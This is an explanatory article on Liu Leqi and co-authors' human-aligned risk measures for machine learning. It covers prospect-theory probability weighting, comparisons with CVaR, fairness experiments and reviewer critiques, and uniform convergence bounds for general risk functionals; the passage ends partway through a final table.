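# Liu Leqi's human-aligned risk measures and learning with general risk functionals

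## Average loss, its alternatives and how people weigh chances

Training a machine-learning model usually means adjusting it until its average error on a set of examples is small. The average is one rule for turning a list of errors into a single number to minimize. Researchers call any such rule a risk functional, a risk measure or a risk. Liu Leqi and several co-authors asked what happens when the average is replaced with a rule that weights errors the way people seem to weight the outcomes of a gamble. They later proved guarantees for a much wider family of rules.

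Liu began this work at Carnegie Mellon University, where she earned a doctorate in machine learning in 2023. She is now an assistant professor in the University of Texas at Austin's business school, according to the university's page *Leqi Liu*.

Liu, Adarsh Prasad and Pradeep Ravikumar introduced the human-weighted rule in *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (2019). They wrote *Uniform Convergence of Rank-Weighted Learning* (2020) with Justin Khim. Liu then wrote *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (2022) with Audrey Huang, Zachary Lipton and Kamyar Azizzadenesheli.

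### Two models with one average

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is on one example, and a larger loss is worse. Suppose two models are tested on the same twenty examples. The steady model has a loss of 5 on every example. The spiky model has a loss of 0 on nineteen examples, which it gets exactly right, and a loss of 100 on the twentieth. Both models have a total loss of 100, so both have an average loss of 5.

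A model's loss distribution describes how its losses are spread over examples. It can be written as a function F, where F(r) is the share of losses at or below r. For the steady model, F is 0 until r reaches 5 and 1 from there on. For the spiky model, F is 0.95 from r = 0 until r reaches 100, where it rises to 1. A risk functional takes F and returns one number. Because F records the sizes of the losses but not which example produced each one, that number can't depend on who bore them.

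The usual risk functional is the expected loss, E[ℓ(θ; Z)], which is the average loss over every example the model might meet. Here θ is the model's parameters, Z is a random example and ℓ is the loss. Since nobody has every example, practitioners choose the model with the smallest average loss on the training sample, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; Zᵢ), which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). ERM makes sense only if the sample averages are close to the true averages for all candidate models at once, a property called uniform convergence.

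ERM gives no reason to prefer the steady model to the spiky one. That is fine for film recommendations, where one dreadful suggestion in twenty does little harm. But if the twentieth example represents a twentieth of the population, the spiky model fails the same people every time, and its average loss does not reflect this.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a well-known alternative to average loss that comes from finance, where analysts use it to judge portfolios. CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of losses. With twenty examples, CVaR at α = 0.05 is the single worst loss, and at α = 0.25 it is the average of the worst five.

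| Risk functional | Steady model | Spiky model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5 | 5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 5 | 20 |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 5 | 50 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 5 | 100 |

CVaR separates the two models, and the gap widens as α gets smaller. But it ignores every example outside the worst fraction. A model with a loss of 100 on all twenty examples has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.05, the same as the spiky model that got nineteen of them right. The expected loss weights every example equally, while CVaR puts a weight of 1/α on the tail and zero on the rest. Many weightings lie between these two, and Liu's proposal for one came from psychology.

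### Cumulative prospect theory

For most of the twentieth century, the standard account of choice under risk was expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the worth of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) introduced an alternative with three parts, called cumulative prospect theory (CPT). It describes how people choose between gambles, not how they should.

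The first is a reference point. People treat outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, rather than as levels of final wealth.

A value function then converts gains and losses into felt worth. It flattens as amounts grow in either direction and is steeper for losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's fit, a gain of x dollars is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars is worth −2.25 · x^0.88. A $100 loss counts 2.25 times as much as a $100 gain, while a $200 loss counts about 1.84 times as much as a $100 loss. Brown, Imai and colleagues pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and estimated a slightly lower average multiplier for losses, between 1.8 and 2.1.

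The last part is the probability weighting function, w, and it is the only one that Liu and colleagues borrow. It turns probabilities into the weights people seem to give them. For losses the 1992 curve is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

For a 5% chance, the numerator is 0.05^0.69, or about 0.127. The bracket is 0.127 + 0.965 = 1.092, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.136. The weight is 0.127 / 1.136, or about 0.11, so a 5% chance of a loss counts as about 11%. Similarly, a 1% chance counts as 4%, an even chance as 45% and a 95% chance as 85%. The curve is an inverse S, steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in the middle.

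Tversky and Kahneman's theory is "cumulative" because it applies w to running totals of probability. Applying w to each outcome's own probability could lead to a person preferring a gamble that is worse in every respect. The weight on a loss is instead w(chance of a loss at least this bad) minus w(chance of something strictly worse). In their example, someone rolls a die, wins the number shown in dollars if it is even and pays it if it is odd. Losses of $5, $3 and $1 each have a true probability of 1/6, about 0.17, but the 0.69 curve gives them weights of 0.23, 0.12 and 0.10, because the weight depends on how the outcome ranks.

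Liu and colleagues show how weighting probabilities affects model choice with two models similar to the steady and spiky ones. One loses 100 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, and the other always loses 5.01. The first has the lower expected loss, 5 against 5.01. But if we replace the 5% with its weight of 11% and keep the losses the same, the first model scores about 11 and the second still scores 5.01. Their human risk extends this to a whole loss distribution by taking the average loss after w has reshaped F.

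Under CPT, people are cautious about rare losses but take risks when a loss is nearly certain. Tversky and Kahneman's median subject treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $8 for certain, which is more than the average loss of $5. The same subject treated a 95% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a certain loss of $84, which is less than the average loss of $95. Applied to models, the second pattern means preferring a model with a loss of 100 on 95% of examples and 0 on the rest to one with a steady loss of 90, even though the first model's average loss is 95.

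### What the gambling experiments support

The evidence for these curves comes almost entirely from choices between amounts of money. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer displayed a gamble, say a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount in turn. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, then narrowed down the point at which the student switched between the gamble and the sure amount. Each student went through 28 gambles over gains and 28 over losses.

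Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four elements of the pattern: caution about likely gains and unlikely losses, and risk-seeking about unlikely gains and likely losses. Individual answers were noisy, however. When students saw the same gamble in two sessions, their answers had a correlation of only 0.55. Students also received a flat $25 whatever they chose, so nobody lost any money (though Tversky and Kahneman cite other experiments in which real payoffs made little difference). The formula fits well only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Closer to zero, the two warn, people may greatly exaggerate a chance or ignore it altogether. This is a problem for machine learning, where the loss that matters may occur once in ten thousand examples.

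Later evidence supports the inverse-S curve. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 subjects in 69 countries. Their key parameter, likelihood sensitivity, is 1 when people take probabilities at face value and below 1 when the curve is an inverse S. The mean was 0.68, with a 95% credible interval from 0.66 to 0.70. They put the probability that a new study would find a value below 1 at 99.2%.

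The shape is about as secure as findings in this field get, but its exact size is less certain. Imai and colleagues could explain only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity between studies, and the best predictor they found was the method experimenters had used to elicit choices. If the curve changes with the method, there is no single human curve to copy into a training procedure. About 80% of the estimates also come from university students.

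Another gap is specific to Liu's use of the theory. More than 80% of the tasks in that collection were gambles with two outcomes, as were most of the gambles in the 1992 experiment. With two outcomes, the ranking rule makes little or no difference to the predictions. A loss distribution has thousands of outcomes, and the ranking rule determines how much weight each one gets. Bernheim and Sprenger claimed in 2020 to have falsified the rule in a direct experimental test. Wakker, in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, answers that their subjects were using rules of thumb rather than expressing genuine preferences. He also objects that the result was not new, since others had falsified rank dependence many times before, so even a defender of the rule does not treat it as an exact law.

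A deeper dispute is whether the curve reflects what people want or how they miscalculate. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value riskless versions of the same problems, such as 10% of $25 paid for certain instead of a 10% chance of $25. The familiar distortions appeared anyway, often just as strongly. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, re-analysed the data and traced the result to the 75% of subjects who had answered at least one comprehension question wrong. Oprea's *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) does not contest that the effect seems to vanish at the median of the remaining quarter, but argues that it survives at the mean and that the median summarizes these data poorly.

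A model trained with a "human-aligned" risk serves people's preferences if the curve describing how they weigh chances expresses a preference. If the curve instead reflects an arithmetic mistake, training builds that mistake into the model and would have to be justified by its results rather than by its fidelity to people.

### Prospect theory in machine learning before 2019

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues put CPT into a learning algorithm before Liu and colleagues did. Their 2015 paper, *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, combines CPT with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to act for good long-run results. To their knowledge, nobody had combined the two before. Their running example is traffic control, where the outcomes are travellers' delays and the aim is a pattern of delays that travellers would find acceptable, which may differ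 from the pattern with the lowest average.

The first obstacle is estimating the CPT value, which a sample mean can't do however many outcomes it includes, because w acts on the whole distribution. Prashanth and colleagues therefore collect n outcomes, sort them, multiply each by the difference in w between neighbouring ranks, and add up the results. To improve the program's behaviour, they shift its parameters both ways along a random direction, estimate the CPT value at each point, and move the parameters towards the better one.

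The number of samples needed for an error of ε depends on the shape of w. If the slope of w is bounded, that number grows like 1/ε², as it does for an ordinary average, so halving the error takes four times the data. Tversky and Kahneman's curve becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1. With the 0.69 exponent, Prashanth and colleagues' bound grows like 1/ε^2.9, so by that bound halving the error takes about seven and a half times the data.

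In *Weighted bandits*, Gopalan, Prashanth and colleagues (2016) studied a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only the loss from that option. Their example is a phone app that chooses a commuter's daily route. Most people would accept a slightly longer drive to avoid a small chance of an hours-long jam, so the route with the lowest average delay may be the wrong recommendation.

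Standard bandit algorithms get this wrong however long they run, because they track average loss. Given the earlier choice between a 5% chance of losing 100 and a sure loss of 5.01, they settle on the gamble. Under the 0.69 curve, the gamble's weighted loss is about 6 higher than the sure loss, so the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm, W-UCB, estimates each option's full distribution, subtracts a margin of error from its weighted loss and picks the option with the lowest result. The margin is widest for options it has seldom tried, so it tries them again, and the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Gopalan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do essentially better across all weighting curves of this type.

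Liu and colleagues cite both papers and apply the idea to supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. Every outcome there is a loss, so the split between gains and losses no longer applies. The new difficulty is that an enormous set of possible models must be compared using one fixed sample of examples, whereas a commuter's app can try each of a few routes many times.

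## Choosing a risk measure that weights losses as people do

To weight losses as people do, a practitioner has to turn the CPT curve into a formula that scores a model. Liu and colleagues do this by weighting each loss according to its rank. They define a model's human risk as

R_H(θ; w) = E[ℓ(θ; Z) · w′(F(ℓ(θ; Z)))].

Here F converts the loss on a random example into its rank, which runs from 0 for the lowest loss to 1 for the highest. The weight on that loss is w′, the slope of the weighting curve w at that rank, and human risk is the average of loss times weight. Since w rises from 0 to 1, the weights average 1. When w is a straight line, every weight equals 1 and human risk is the expected loss.

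Liu and colleagues also show that w(F) is a valid loss distribution, so human risk is the average loss in an imaginary population where very good and very bad results are more common than they really are.

The definition leaves out CPT's reference point and value function, which Liu and colleagues call outside the scope of their paper. A loss of 200 therefore counts exactly twice as much as a loss of 100 at the same rank, and losses don't get the extra multiplier that CPT gives them. In contrast, *KTO* (2024), by other researchers, centers on a value function measured from a reference point and uses prospect theory to explain why methods for aligning language models work.

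### The curve and its two parameters

Tversky and Kahneman's curve is infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so it would put unlimited weight on the very best and very worst losses. Liu and colleagues use a polynomial instead, which they take from Marc Oliver Rieger and Mei Wang's earlier work on CPT:

w(F) = (3 − 3b)/(a² − a + 1) · [F³ − (a + 1)F² + aF] + F.

The bracket equals F(F − 1)(F − a), so it is zero at 0, 1 and a. The fixed point a is therefore the only rank between 0 and 1 that the curve does not change. Above a the bracket is negative, so w(F) is less than F. Fewer losses then appear to lie below any given level, which exaggerates the chance of a worse loss.

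The parameter b is the smallest weight that any loss gets. The slope of the polynomial is

w′(F) = (3 − 3b)/(a² − a + 1) · [3F² − 2(a + 1)F + a] + 1.

The weight is lowest at F = (a + 1)/3, where the bracket equals −(a² − a + 1)/3. The denominators cancel, so the minimum weight is 1 − (1 − b) = b. As b approaches 1, the curve straightens and human risk approaches the expected loss.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues set a = 0.5, which makes the weights symmetric. For the two tests on real data, they set b = 0.3, which gives the middle loss a weight of 0.3 and the smallest and largest losses a weight of 2.4 each.

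| Rank of the loss | Expected loss | Human risk (a = 0.5, b = 0.3) | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best) | 1 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 1 (worst) | 1 | 2.4 | 20 |

Roughly the best fifth and the worst fifth of losses gain weight, and the rest are weighted less. Lowering a shifts weight towards bad losses. At a = 0.4, the best loss has a weight of 2.1 and the worst has a weight of 2.7. But no values of a and b can give a loss more than four times its ordinary weight, so human risk is much milder than CVaR with a small α.

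Liu and colleagues chose b = 0.3 to bring the polynomial close to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median curve for high-ranking losses, though they add that the right a and b depend on the application and the user. Both curves give a 5% chance a weight of about 11%, but they diverge for rarer losses. If a loss occurs once in ten thousand examples, the polynomial multiplies its weight by 2.4 and the 1992 curve by about 17. Tversky and Kahneman didn't trust their own formula for chances that small, so it's hard to say which number is closer to how people weight such losses.

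### Rare disasters and rare successes

In Liu and colleagues' two-model example, ERM picks the spiky model, with its average loss of 5, over a steady loss of 5.01.

Human risk reverses the choice. For the spiky model, F is 0.95 at a loss of 0. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 the polynomial gives

w(0.95) = 2.8 · (0.95 · (−0.05) · 0.45) + 0.95 ≈ 0.890.

The remaining weight of 0.110 goes to the loss of 100, and the spiky model's human risk is about 10.99. The steady model has only one possible loss, so reweighting changes nothing and its human risk is 5.01. The spiky model would be the better choice only if the steady model's loss were above 10.99.

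This calculation uses differences in w rather than the slope w′, which matters when losses tie because the slope formula assumes that losses vary continuously. If we apply the slope formula to the steady model, every example has rank 1 and a weight of 2.4, and the risk is 12.02. The spiky model's is 12.00, so the reversal disappears. Anyone who computes human risk on data with many identical losses should use the differences.

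Human risk can differ between models whose losses have the same mean and variance. Liu and colleagues consider a family of models that each have two possible losses, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. One member has a loss of 0.77 on 95% of examples and 5.36 on the rest. Its mirror image has a loss of 1.23 on 95% of examples and −3.36 on the rest. (The negative loss doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every loss doesn't affect the comparison.) ERM gives both models the same score, as does a rule that adds a penalty for variance, but the first has a human risk of about 1.27 and the second about 0.73.

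The difference lies in skewness, meaning which side of the distribution has the long tail. Liu and colleagues prove that, within this family and at a = 0.5, human risk is above the expected loss when the rare outcome is bad and below it when the rare outcome is good. The gap widens as b falls. CVaR can't behave this way because it and its relatives never fall below the expected loss, as Holland and Tanabe (2021) point out in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*.

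Liu and colleagues also derive a similar curve from information theory, by weighting each loss by the average of two surprises: that of seeing a loss that low or lower, and that of seeing one that high or higher. The resulting curve is an inverse S, and the polynomial with a = 0.5 and b = ln 2 approximates it.

### Three tests on subgroups

Human risk does not use group membership, but Liu and colleagues expected a model trained on it to avoid very large losses for every subgroup. They tested this in three experiments.

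In one experiment, Liu and colleagues built the data so that ERM would fit a minority of examples poorly. Each example had five features drawn from standard normal distributions, and the correct answer was their sum plus a little noise. In the 5% of cases where the first feature exceeded 1.645, they added that feature to the sum a second time. A linear model has a single coefficient for the first feature, so it can't fit both the majority, which needs a coefficient of 1, and the minority, which needs a larger one. They trained on 2,000 examples and tested on 20,000.

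For values of b below 1, the minority's loss was lower under human risk than under ERM, and the advantage shrank as b approached 1. CVaR with a small α reduced the minority's loss even further, but the majority's loss was higher. As α approached 1, the minority's loss under CVaR rose steeply. These results show that human risk can help a minority whose examples have the largest losses, but not how often real minorities are in that position, because the experiment was designed to put the minority there.

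A second experiment used the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants, where the task is to predict who will reoffend. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. For each of seven yes-or-no attributes, they split the test set into two groups and recorded the higher of the two error rates. These rates varied less across the attributes under human risk than under ERM, but overall error was higher. Similar worst-group rates across attributes don't mean a smaller gap between the two groups, and evenness that comes with more errors may leave nobody better off.

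The third experiment is the only one with published numbers. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network with 10 random seeds to classify the gender of faces in the UTKFace dataset, and compared its results for white people with those for everyone else. They tested human risk against ERM and reweighing, which adjusts the weights of training examples to remove the statistical link between race and label. Unlike human risk, reweighing requires a record of each person's race.

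| Measure (mean ± standard deviation) | Human risk | Reweighing | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8751 ± 0.0052 | 0.8767 ± 0.0067 | 0.8767 ± 0.0060 |
| Statistical parity difference | −0.0825 ± 0.0220 | −0.0875 ± 0.0212 | −0.0881 ± 0.0208 |
| Disparate impact | 0.8475 ± 0.0411 | 0.8396 ± 0.0390 | 0.8368 ± 0.0386 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.0440 ± 0.0261 | −0.0518 ± 0.0253 | −0.0502 ± 0.0263 |
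| Average odds difference | −0.0116 ± 0.0202 | −0.0165 ± 0.0177 | −0.0173 ± 0.0188 |
| Theil index | 0.0859 ± 0.0058 | 0.0824 ± 0.0038 | 0.0855 ± 0.0071 |

Statistical parity difference is the gap between the two groups in how often the model predicts a given gender. Disparate impact is the same comparison as a ratio, where 1 means equality. Equal opportunity difference is the gap in how often the model correctly classifies members of one gender, and average odds difference also accounts for false positives. The Theil index measures inequality between individuals. The ideal value is 0 for every measure except accuracy and disparate impact.

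Human risk scores best on the four group measures and slightly worse than ERM on the Theil index, but the differences are small compared with the noise. On statistical parity, human risk improves on ERM by 0.0056, while the standard deviation across seeds is around 0.02. If we treat the runs as independent, the gap between the two means is about 0.6 of its standard error. The differences on the other group measures and the loss of accuracy are no more decisive. Liu and colleagues also list a gap in false negative rates, but this is the equal opportunity figure with the sign flipped, so it adds no evidence. Even reweighing, which uses race directly, barely changed the figures, so this task may be poorly suited to detecting an effect.

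### What the reviewers asked

Liu and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS, which publishes its reviews. The meta-reviewer praised the idea but found the evaluation weak and called the submission "borderline". After reading the authors' reply, one reviewer kept the same score and asked for larger effects and a better reason to expect fairness. The final paper adds reweighing and CVaR as comparisons but still has no significance tests, which the same reviewer had requested.

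That reviewer understood why human risk would discourage drastic losses, but asked why those losses should belong to minorities. According to the reviews of Liu and colleagues' paper, the submitted version predicted that human risk would avoid drastic losses "for minority groups". The final version has "for all subpopulations" in a similar sentence. This broadens the claim without giving the missing reason, so its support has to come from the experiments. If a minority's losses were near the median rather than in the tail, training on human risk at b = 0.3 would give those people less than a third of the weight they have under ERM. Another reviewer doubted that human perceptions of risk were a sound standard for fairness, and the final paper does not defend that assumption.

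A separate worry was whether a theory about gambles with money applies to training losses. Liu and colleagues do respond to this one in the final paper. People mostly care whether a classifier is right, but training usually replaces the count of mistakes with a smoother substitute, such as the hinge loss. They argue that because the substitute is usually at least as large as the true loss, aversion to drastic losses carries over from one to the other.

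That argument is weak for classifiers. If a mistake has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and the model errs on a share e of examples, its human risk is 1 − w(1 − e). This rises whenever e rises, so the classifier with the lowest average loss also has the lowest human risk. Holland and Tanabe note a similar result for CVaR. Any difference that human risk makes to a classifier must therefore come from the shape of the substitute loss. The reviewer had asked for evidence that people weigh such losses the way CPT describes, and the paper has none.

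The same reviewer asked why anyone should give extra weight to the lowest losses, and feared that a model might improve its best results while making its worst results worse. Liu and colleagues don't answer this directly. The harm is often small, because the lowest losses are close to zero and multiplying them by 2.4 adds little. It is serious when most people do badly. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, a model with a loss of 100 on 95% of examples and 0 on the rest has a human risk of about 89, so it ranks ahead of a model with a loss of 90 on every example. It also ranks ahead under CPT.

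Copying people more faithfully wouldn't fix this, because Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses gives about 15% of the weight to the best 5% of outcomes and only 11% to the worst 5%. A practitioner could instead lower a, since the weight on the best loss falls towards 1 as a approaches 0. But the practitioner would then be deciding what the model ought to do rather than describing how people choose.

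### Human risk or CVaR

If the aim is to protect people in the tail, CVaR seems the more direct tool, as the same reviewer pointed out. In the added comparison on synthetic data, CVaR protected the minority better but left the majority worse off. This comparison addresses the reviewer's point only in part, since Liu and colleagues didn't run CVaR on COMPAS or UTKFace.

CVaR also guarantees that if a group makes up at least a fraction α of the population, its average loss can't exceed CVaR at level α, which is the average loss of the worst-off fraction α. Holland and Tanabe derive similar bounds for a wider family of worst-case measures. Human risk gives a much looser bound. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and with no negative losses, the average loss of a 5% group can be as high as 9.1 times the human risk. The corresponding factor for the expected loss is 20. In her doctoral thesis, *Human-Centered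 Machine Learning*, Liu (2023) suggests CVaR for cases where nobody recorded who belongs to a minority.

The case for human risk is that it sacrifices less performance on the majority than CVaR does. In *RiskyZoo*, a software library that Liu also worked on, Wong, Huang and colleagues (2022) repeated the synthetic minority test with several more measures. CVaR again had the lowest minority loss and the highest majority loss. Human risk had a lower minority loss than ERM and a lower majority loss than CVaR.

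Wong and colleagues also trained classifiers on data where one class made up 10% of examples, then tested them on data where that class was the large majority. The model trained on expected loss got 20% of test examples right, the one trained on human risk 28% and the one trained on CVaR 59%. The CVaR model did better largely because it kept its predicted probabilities near one half. Its average test loss was 0.66, close to the 0.69 of a model that always gives both classes equal probability.

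Mislabelled training data reverses that order. An example with the wrong label tends to have a large loss, so any measure that emphasizes large losses pushes the model to fit the wrong label. When Wong and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training labels and left the test labels clean, the average test loss was 0.30 for ERM, 0.35 for a mild form of human risk (b = 0.8) and 0.66 for CVaR. Trimmed risk, which discards the highest and lowest losses before averaging, did best at 0.19.

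## Estimating many risks from one sample

The experiments above estimated every risk from a finite sample, and training picks the model that scores best on that sample. Its score may be due to luck. Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 20 yes-or-no questions. There is a 72% chance that at least one of them gets 17 or more right, and it will still average only 50% on new questions.

Uniform convergence limits how much sampling error can affect the choice of model. Suppose every model's estimated risk is within ε of its true risk, and the learner chooses the model with the lowest estimate. That model's true risk is at most ε above its estimate. Its estimate is no higher than the estimate for the best model in the class, which is at most ε above the best model's true risk. So the chosen model's true risk is at most 2ε above the lowest in the class.

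The standard proofs for average loss rely on each example adding an independent term to the total. With rank-based weights, the terms are no longer independent, because each weight depends on the entire sample. For example, CVaR at α = 0.05 puts a weight of 20 on the worst of twenty losses and 0 on the rest. If an even larger loss replaces one of the others, the new loss gets the weight of 20 and the previous worst loss gets 0.

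### Weights that bend and weights that jump

Khim, Leqi and colleagues (2020) dealt with this dependence in two steps in *Uniform Convergence of Rank-weighted Learning*. (Citations often list Liu as Leqi.) They first gave each loss the weight for its true rank, which makes the terms independent again. They then bounded the extra error from using sample ranks instead. That error depends on how abruptly w′ changes.

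For human risk with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, w′ changes by at most 8.4 times the change in rank. If a loss's rank in the sample is off by 0.01, its weight is off by at most 0.084. A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz. When w′ is Lipschitz, Khim and colleagues' bound on the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), the usual rate for an average over n examples.

CVaR's w′ is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1/α at the edge of the tail. When α is 0.05, even a tiny error in the rank of a loss near the edge can change its weight from 0 to 20. If every rank is within ε of the truth, only losses near the edge can get the wrong weight, and their share is roughly ε. But the proof uses the root mean square of the errors in the weights, which is then about √ε. Since ε shrinks as n^(−1/2), the bound for CVaR shrinks as n^(−1/4) at best, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four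 times.

Khim and colleagues suspected that a better proof would give a faster rate, and their simulations gave some evidence for this. They took 200 one-parameter logistic regression models, compared each model's risk on a sample with a reference value from 20,000 examples, and recorded the largest gap. As the sample grew from 20 to 22,100 examples, the gap shrank at a similar rate for human risk, CVaR and trimmed risk. The results for the largest samples are not very informative, because the reference values were no more precise than the estimates. Linear regression gave similar results, although the theorem did not cover it because its squared losses had no upper limit.

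### From one distribution to many risks

*Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* avoids the jump by estimating the loss distribution instead of the weights. For each model f, let F̂_f(r) be the share of sample losses at or below r. The next step is to bound the largest gap between the estimated and true distributions, over all models and all values of r:

ε = sup_f sup_r |F̂_f(r) − F_f(r)|.

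This bound also limits the error in the estimated risks. A risk functional ρ is L-Lipschitz if changing F by at most ε everywhere changes the risk by at most L · ε. For every such functional, each model's estimated risk is therefore within L · ε of its true risk, and the model with the lowest estimated risk is at most 2L · ε worse than the best in the class.

The guarantee covers all the Lipschitz risks at once, because they all use the same estimate of F. A practitioner can compute ten risks, or choose one after seeing the results, without loosening the error bound for the estimate of F.

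L can be derived directly for distortion risks. For losses between 0 and D, a distortion risk is the integral of g(1 − F(r)) from 0 to D. If the slope of g is at most K, an error of ε in F changes g(1 − F(r)) by at most K · ε at each r. Integrating over a range of length D then changes the risk by at most K · D · ε, so L = K · D.

This also explains why the error bound for CVaR is better here than the 2020 one. Although CVaR's weights jump, its g is continuous, rising with slope 1/α and then staying flat. CVaR is therefore Lipschitz with L = D/α, and its error shrinks as n^(−1/2).

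Value at risk, the loss at the edge of the worst fraction α, is not Lipschitz. The spiky model has a loss of 100 on 5% of examples, so its value at risk at α = 0.05 is 0. If the share of large losses rises to 5.1%, the value at risk jumps to 100.

Tversky and Kahneman's curve isn't Lipschitz either, because its ends are infinitely steep. The 2022 paper covers such cases with a wider family, the Hölder risks, where the change in risk is at most L · ε^p for some power p. Near each end, the 0.69 curve changes roughly like the distance from that end raised to the power 0.69, so an error of ε in F can become an error proportional to ε^0.69. This matches the 1/ε^2.9 samples in Prashanth and colleagues' bound, since 2/0.69 is about 2.9.

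### Judging a decision rule from old records

Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021) introduced the Lipschitz family in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* for a different problem, judging a new decision rule without trying it out. For example, a clinic might want to know how often a new rule for choosing treatments would go badly wrong, but have results only from its old one. Its records show how each patient did on the treatment given, but not how they would have done on the alternatives.

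Huang and colleagues weight each recorded outcome by the probability that the new rule would have taken that action, divided by the probability that the old rule took it. The weighted share of outcomes at or below r estimates F(r) for the new rule. They cap this estimate at 1 because it can go higher. Their procedure, OPRA, then computes any list of Lipschitz risks from this one estimate and gives each an error of L · ε.

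Old records are much less informative than direct trials. Suppose the old rule chose at random among ten actions and the new rule always picks the same one, so the largest weight is 10. With 50,000 records and 95% confidence, the error in F is at most 0.26 under the simpler bound and 0.087 under a second bound that uses the average squared weight. If the clinic could watch the new rule make 50,000 decisions, the limit would be about 0.006.

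A predictive model can reduce the number of records needed. Huang and colleagues also tested a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts from a model's predictions of the outcomes and uses the records to correct them. They turned two classification datasets into decision problems by treating the labels as actions. On PageBlocks, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth of the data to reach the same error. On OptDigits, where the predictive model was poor at first, it did worse on small samples and better on large ones. The proven bound for the doubly robust estimate is looser than the one for weighting alone, so it does not reflect this advantage.

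Choosing among many rules is harder than judging one, because some candidates will take actions that the old rule never took. Wan, Li and Wu (2026) extend the method to this case in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*. Where the records contain nothing about a candidate's action, they can fill in the worst possible reward. They then choose the candidate with the best lower confidence bound, so a rule isn't chosen merely because its performance is uncertain. The chosen rule's shortfall from the best candidate shrinks as n^(−1/2), provided that the old rule sometimes took the best candidate's actions. The method still requires bounded rewards. Wan and colleagues credit the Lipschitz family partly to a 2018 paper by Cassel and colleagues, although Huang and colleagues had called it novel.

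### Counting orderings instead of models

In supervised learning, the hard part is bounding the error in F for every model in a class that may be infinite. The 2022 paper does this with permutation complexity, which counts the orders in which models can rank the examples by loss.

Three houses, A, B and C, have prices of 1, 2 and 4. Each model predicts a single price for all three, and its loss on each house is the distance between the prediction and the true price.

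| Predictions | Losses on A, B and C | Order from lowest loss to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (1, 2, 4) and (0, 1, 3) | A, B, C |
| 1.8 and 2.2 | (0.8, 0.2, 2.2) and (1.2, 0.2, 1.8) | B, A, C |
| 2.6 and 2.8 | (1.6, 0.6, 1.4) and (1.8, 0.8, 1.2) | B, C, A |
| 3.5 and 5 | (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (4, 3, 1) | C, B, A |

These eight models have eight different patterns of loss but only four orderings. Adding more predictions would add loss patterns without adding any orderings.

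Orderings matter because F̂(r) depends only on which examples have losses at or below r. As r rises, examples enter that set in order of increasing loss. For the predictions 0 and 1, the set grows from empty to A, then A and B, then all three. The two models produce the same sets at different values of r, so adding the second model creates no new way for a large error to occur by chance. With n examples, each ordering produces at most n + 1 sets.

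The bound on ε depends on the logarithm of the number of orderings, divided by n. For single-price models and 50,000 houses, there are at most about 1.25 billion orderings. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 21, so the bound is small even though the class is infinite. If a class can produce every possible ordering, however, the logarithm is about 490,000 and the bound is useless. This could happen with a neural network flexible enough to fit any set of answers.

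The abstract of *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* describes its uniform bounds on F as the first, but Khim and colleagues had already assumed such a bound in 2020. They noted that a standard argument gives the bound when the class has a finite VC dimension, an older measure of how many ways a class can split a set of examples. They also showed that this dimension is at most d + 2 for linear models with d features and logistic loss. The newer parts of the 2022 paper are permutation complexity and the use of one bound on F to derive bounds for a whole family of risks.

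### What the bound gives for five models

For a short list of models, counting the models themselves is enough. With 5 models, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the 2022 theorem bounds the error in F by about 0.016. The proof in the appendix supports only a weaker bound of 0.027, in which the term for the number of models is doubled.

The bound of 0.016 still holds, because an older result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, gives a smaller one. It states that the chance that one estimated distribution is off by more than ε anywhere is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For five models, the chance that at least one is off by more than ε is at most five times that, or 10e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives ε = 0.0073.

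Multiplying by L gives the error in each risk for losses between 0 and 1:

| Risk | L | Error if ε = 0.016 | Error if ε = 0.0073 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
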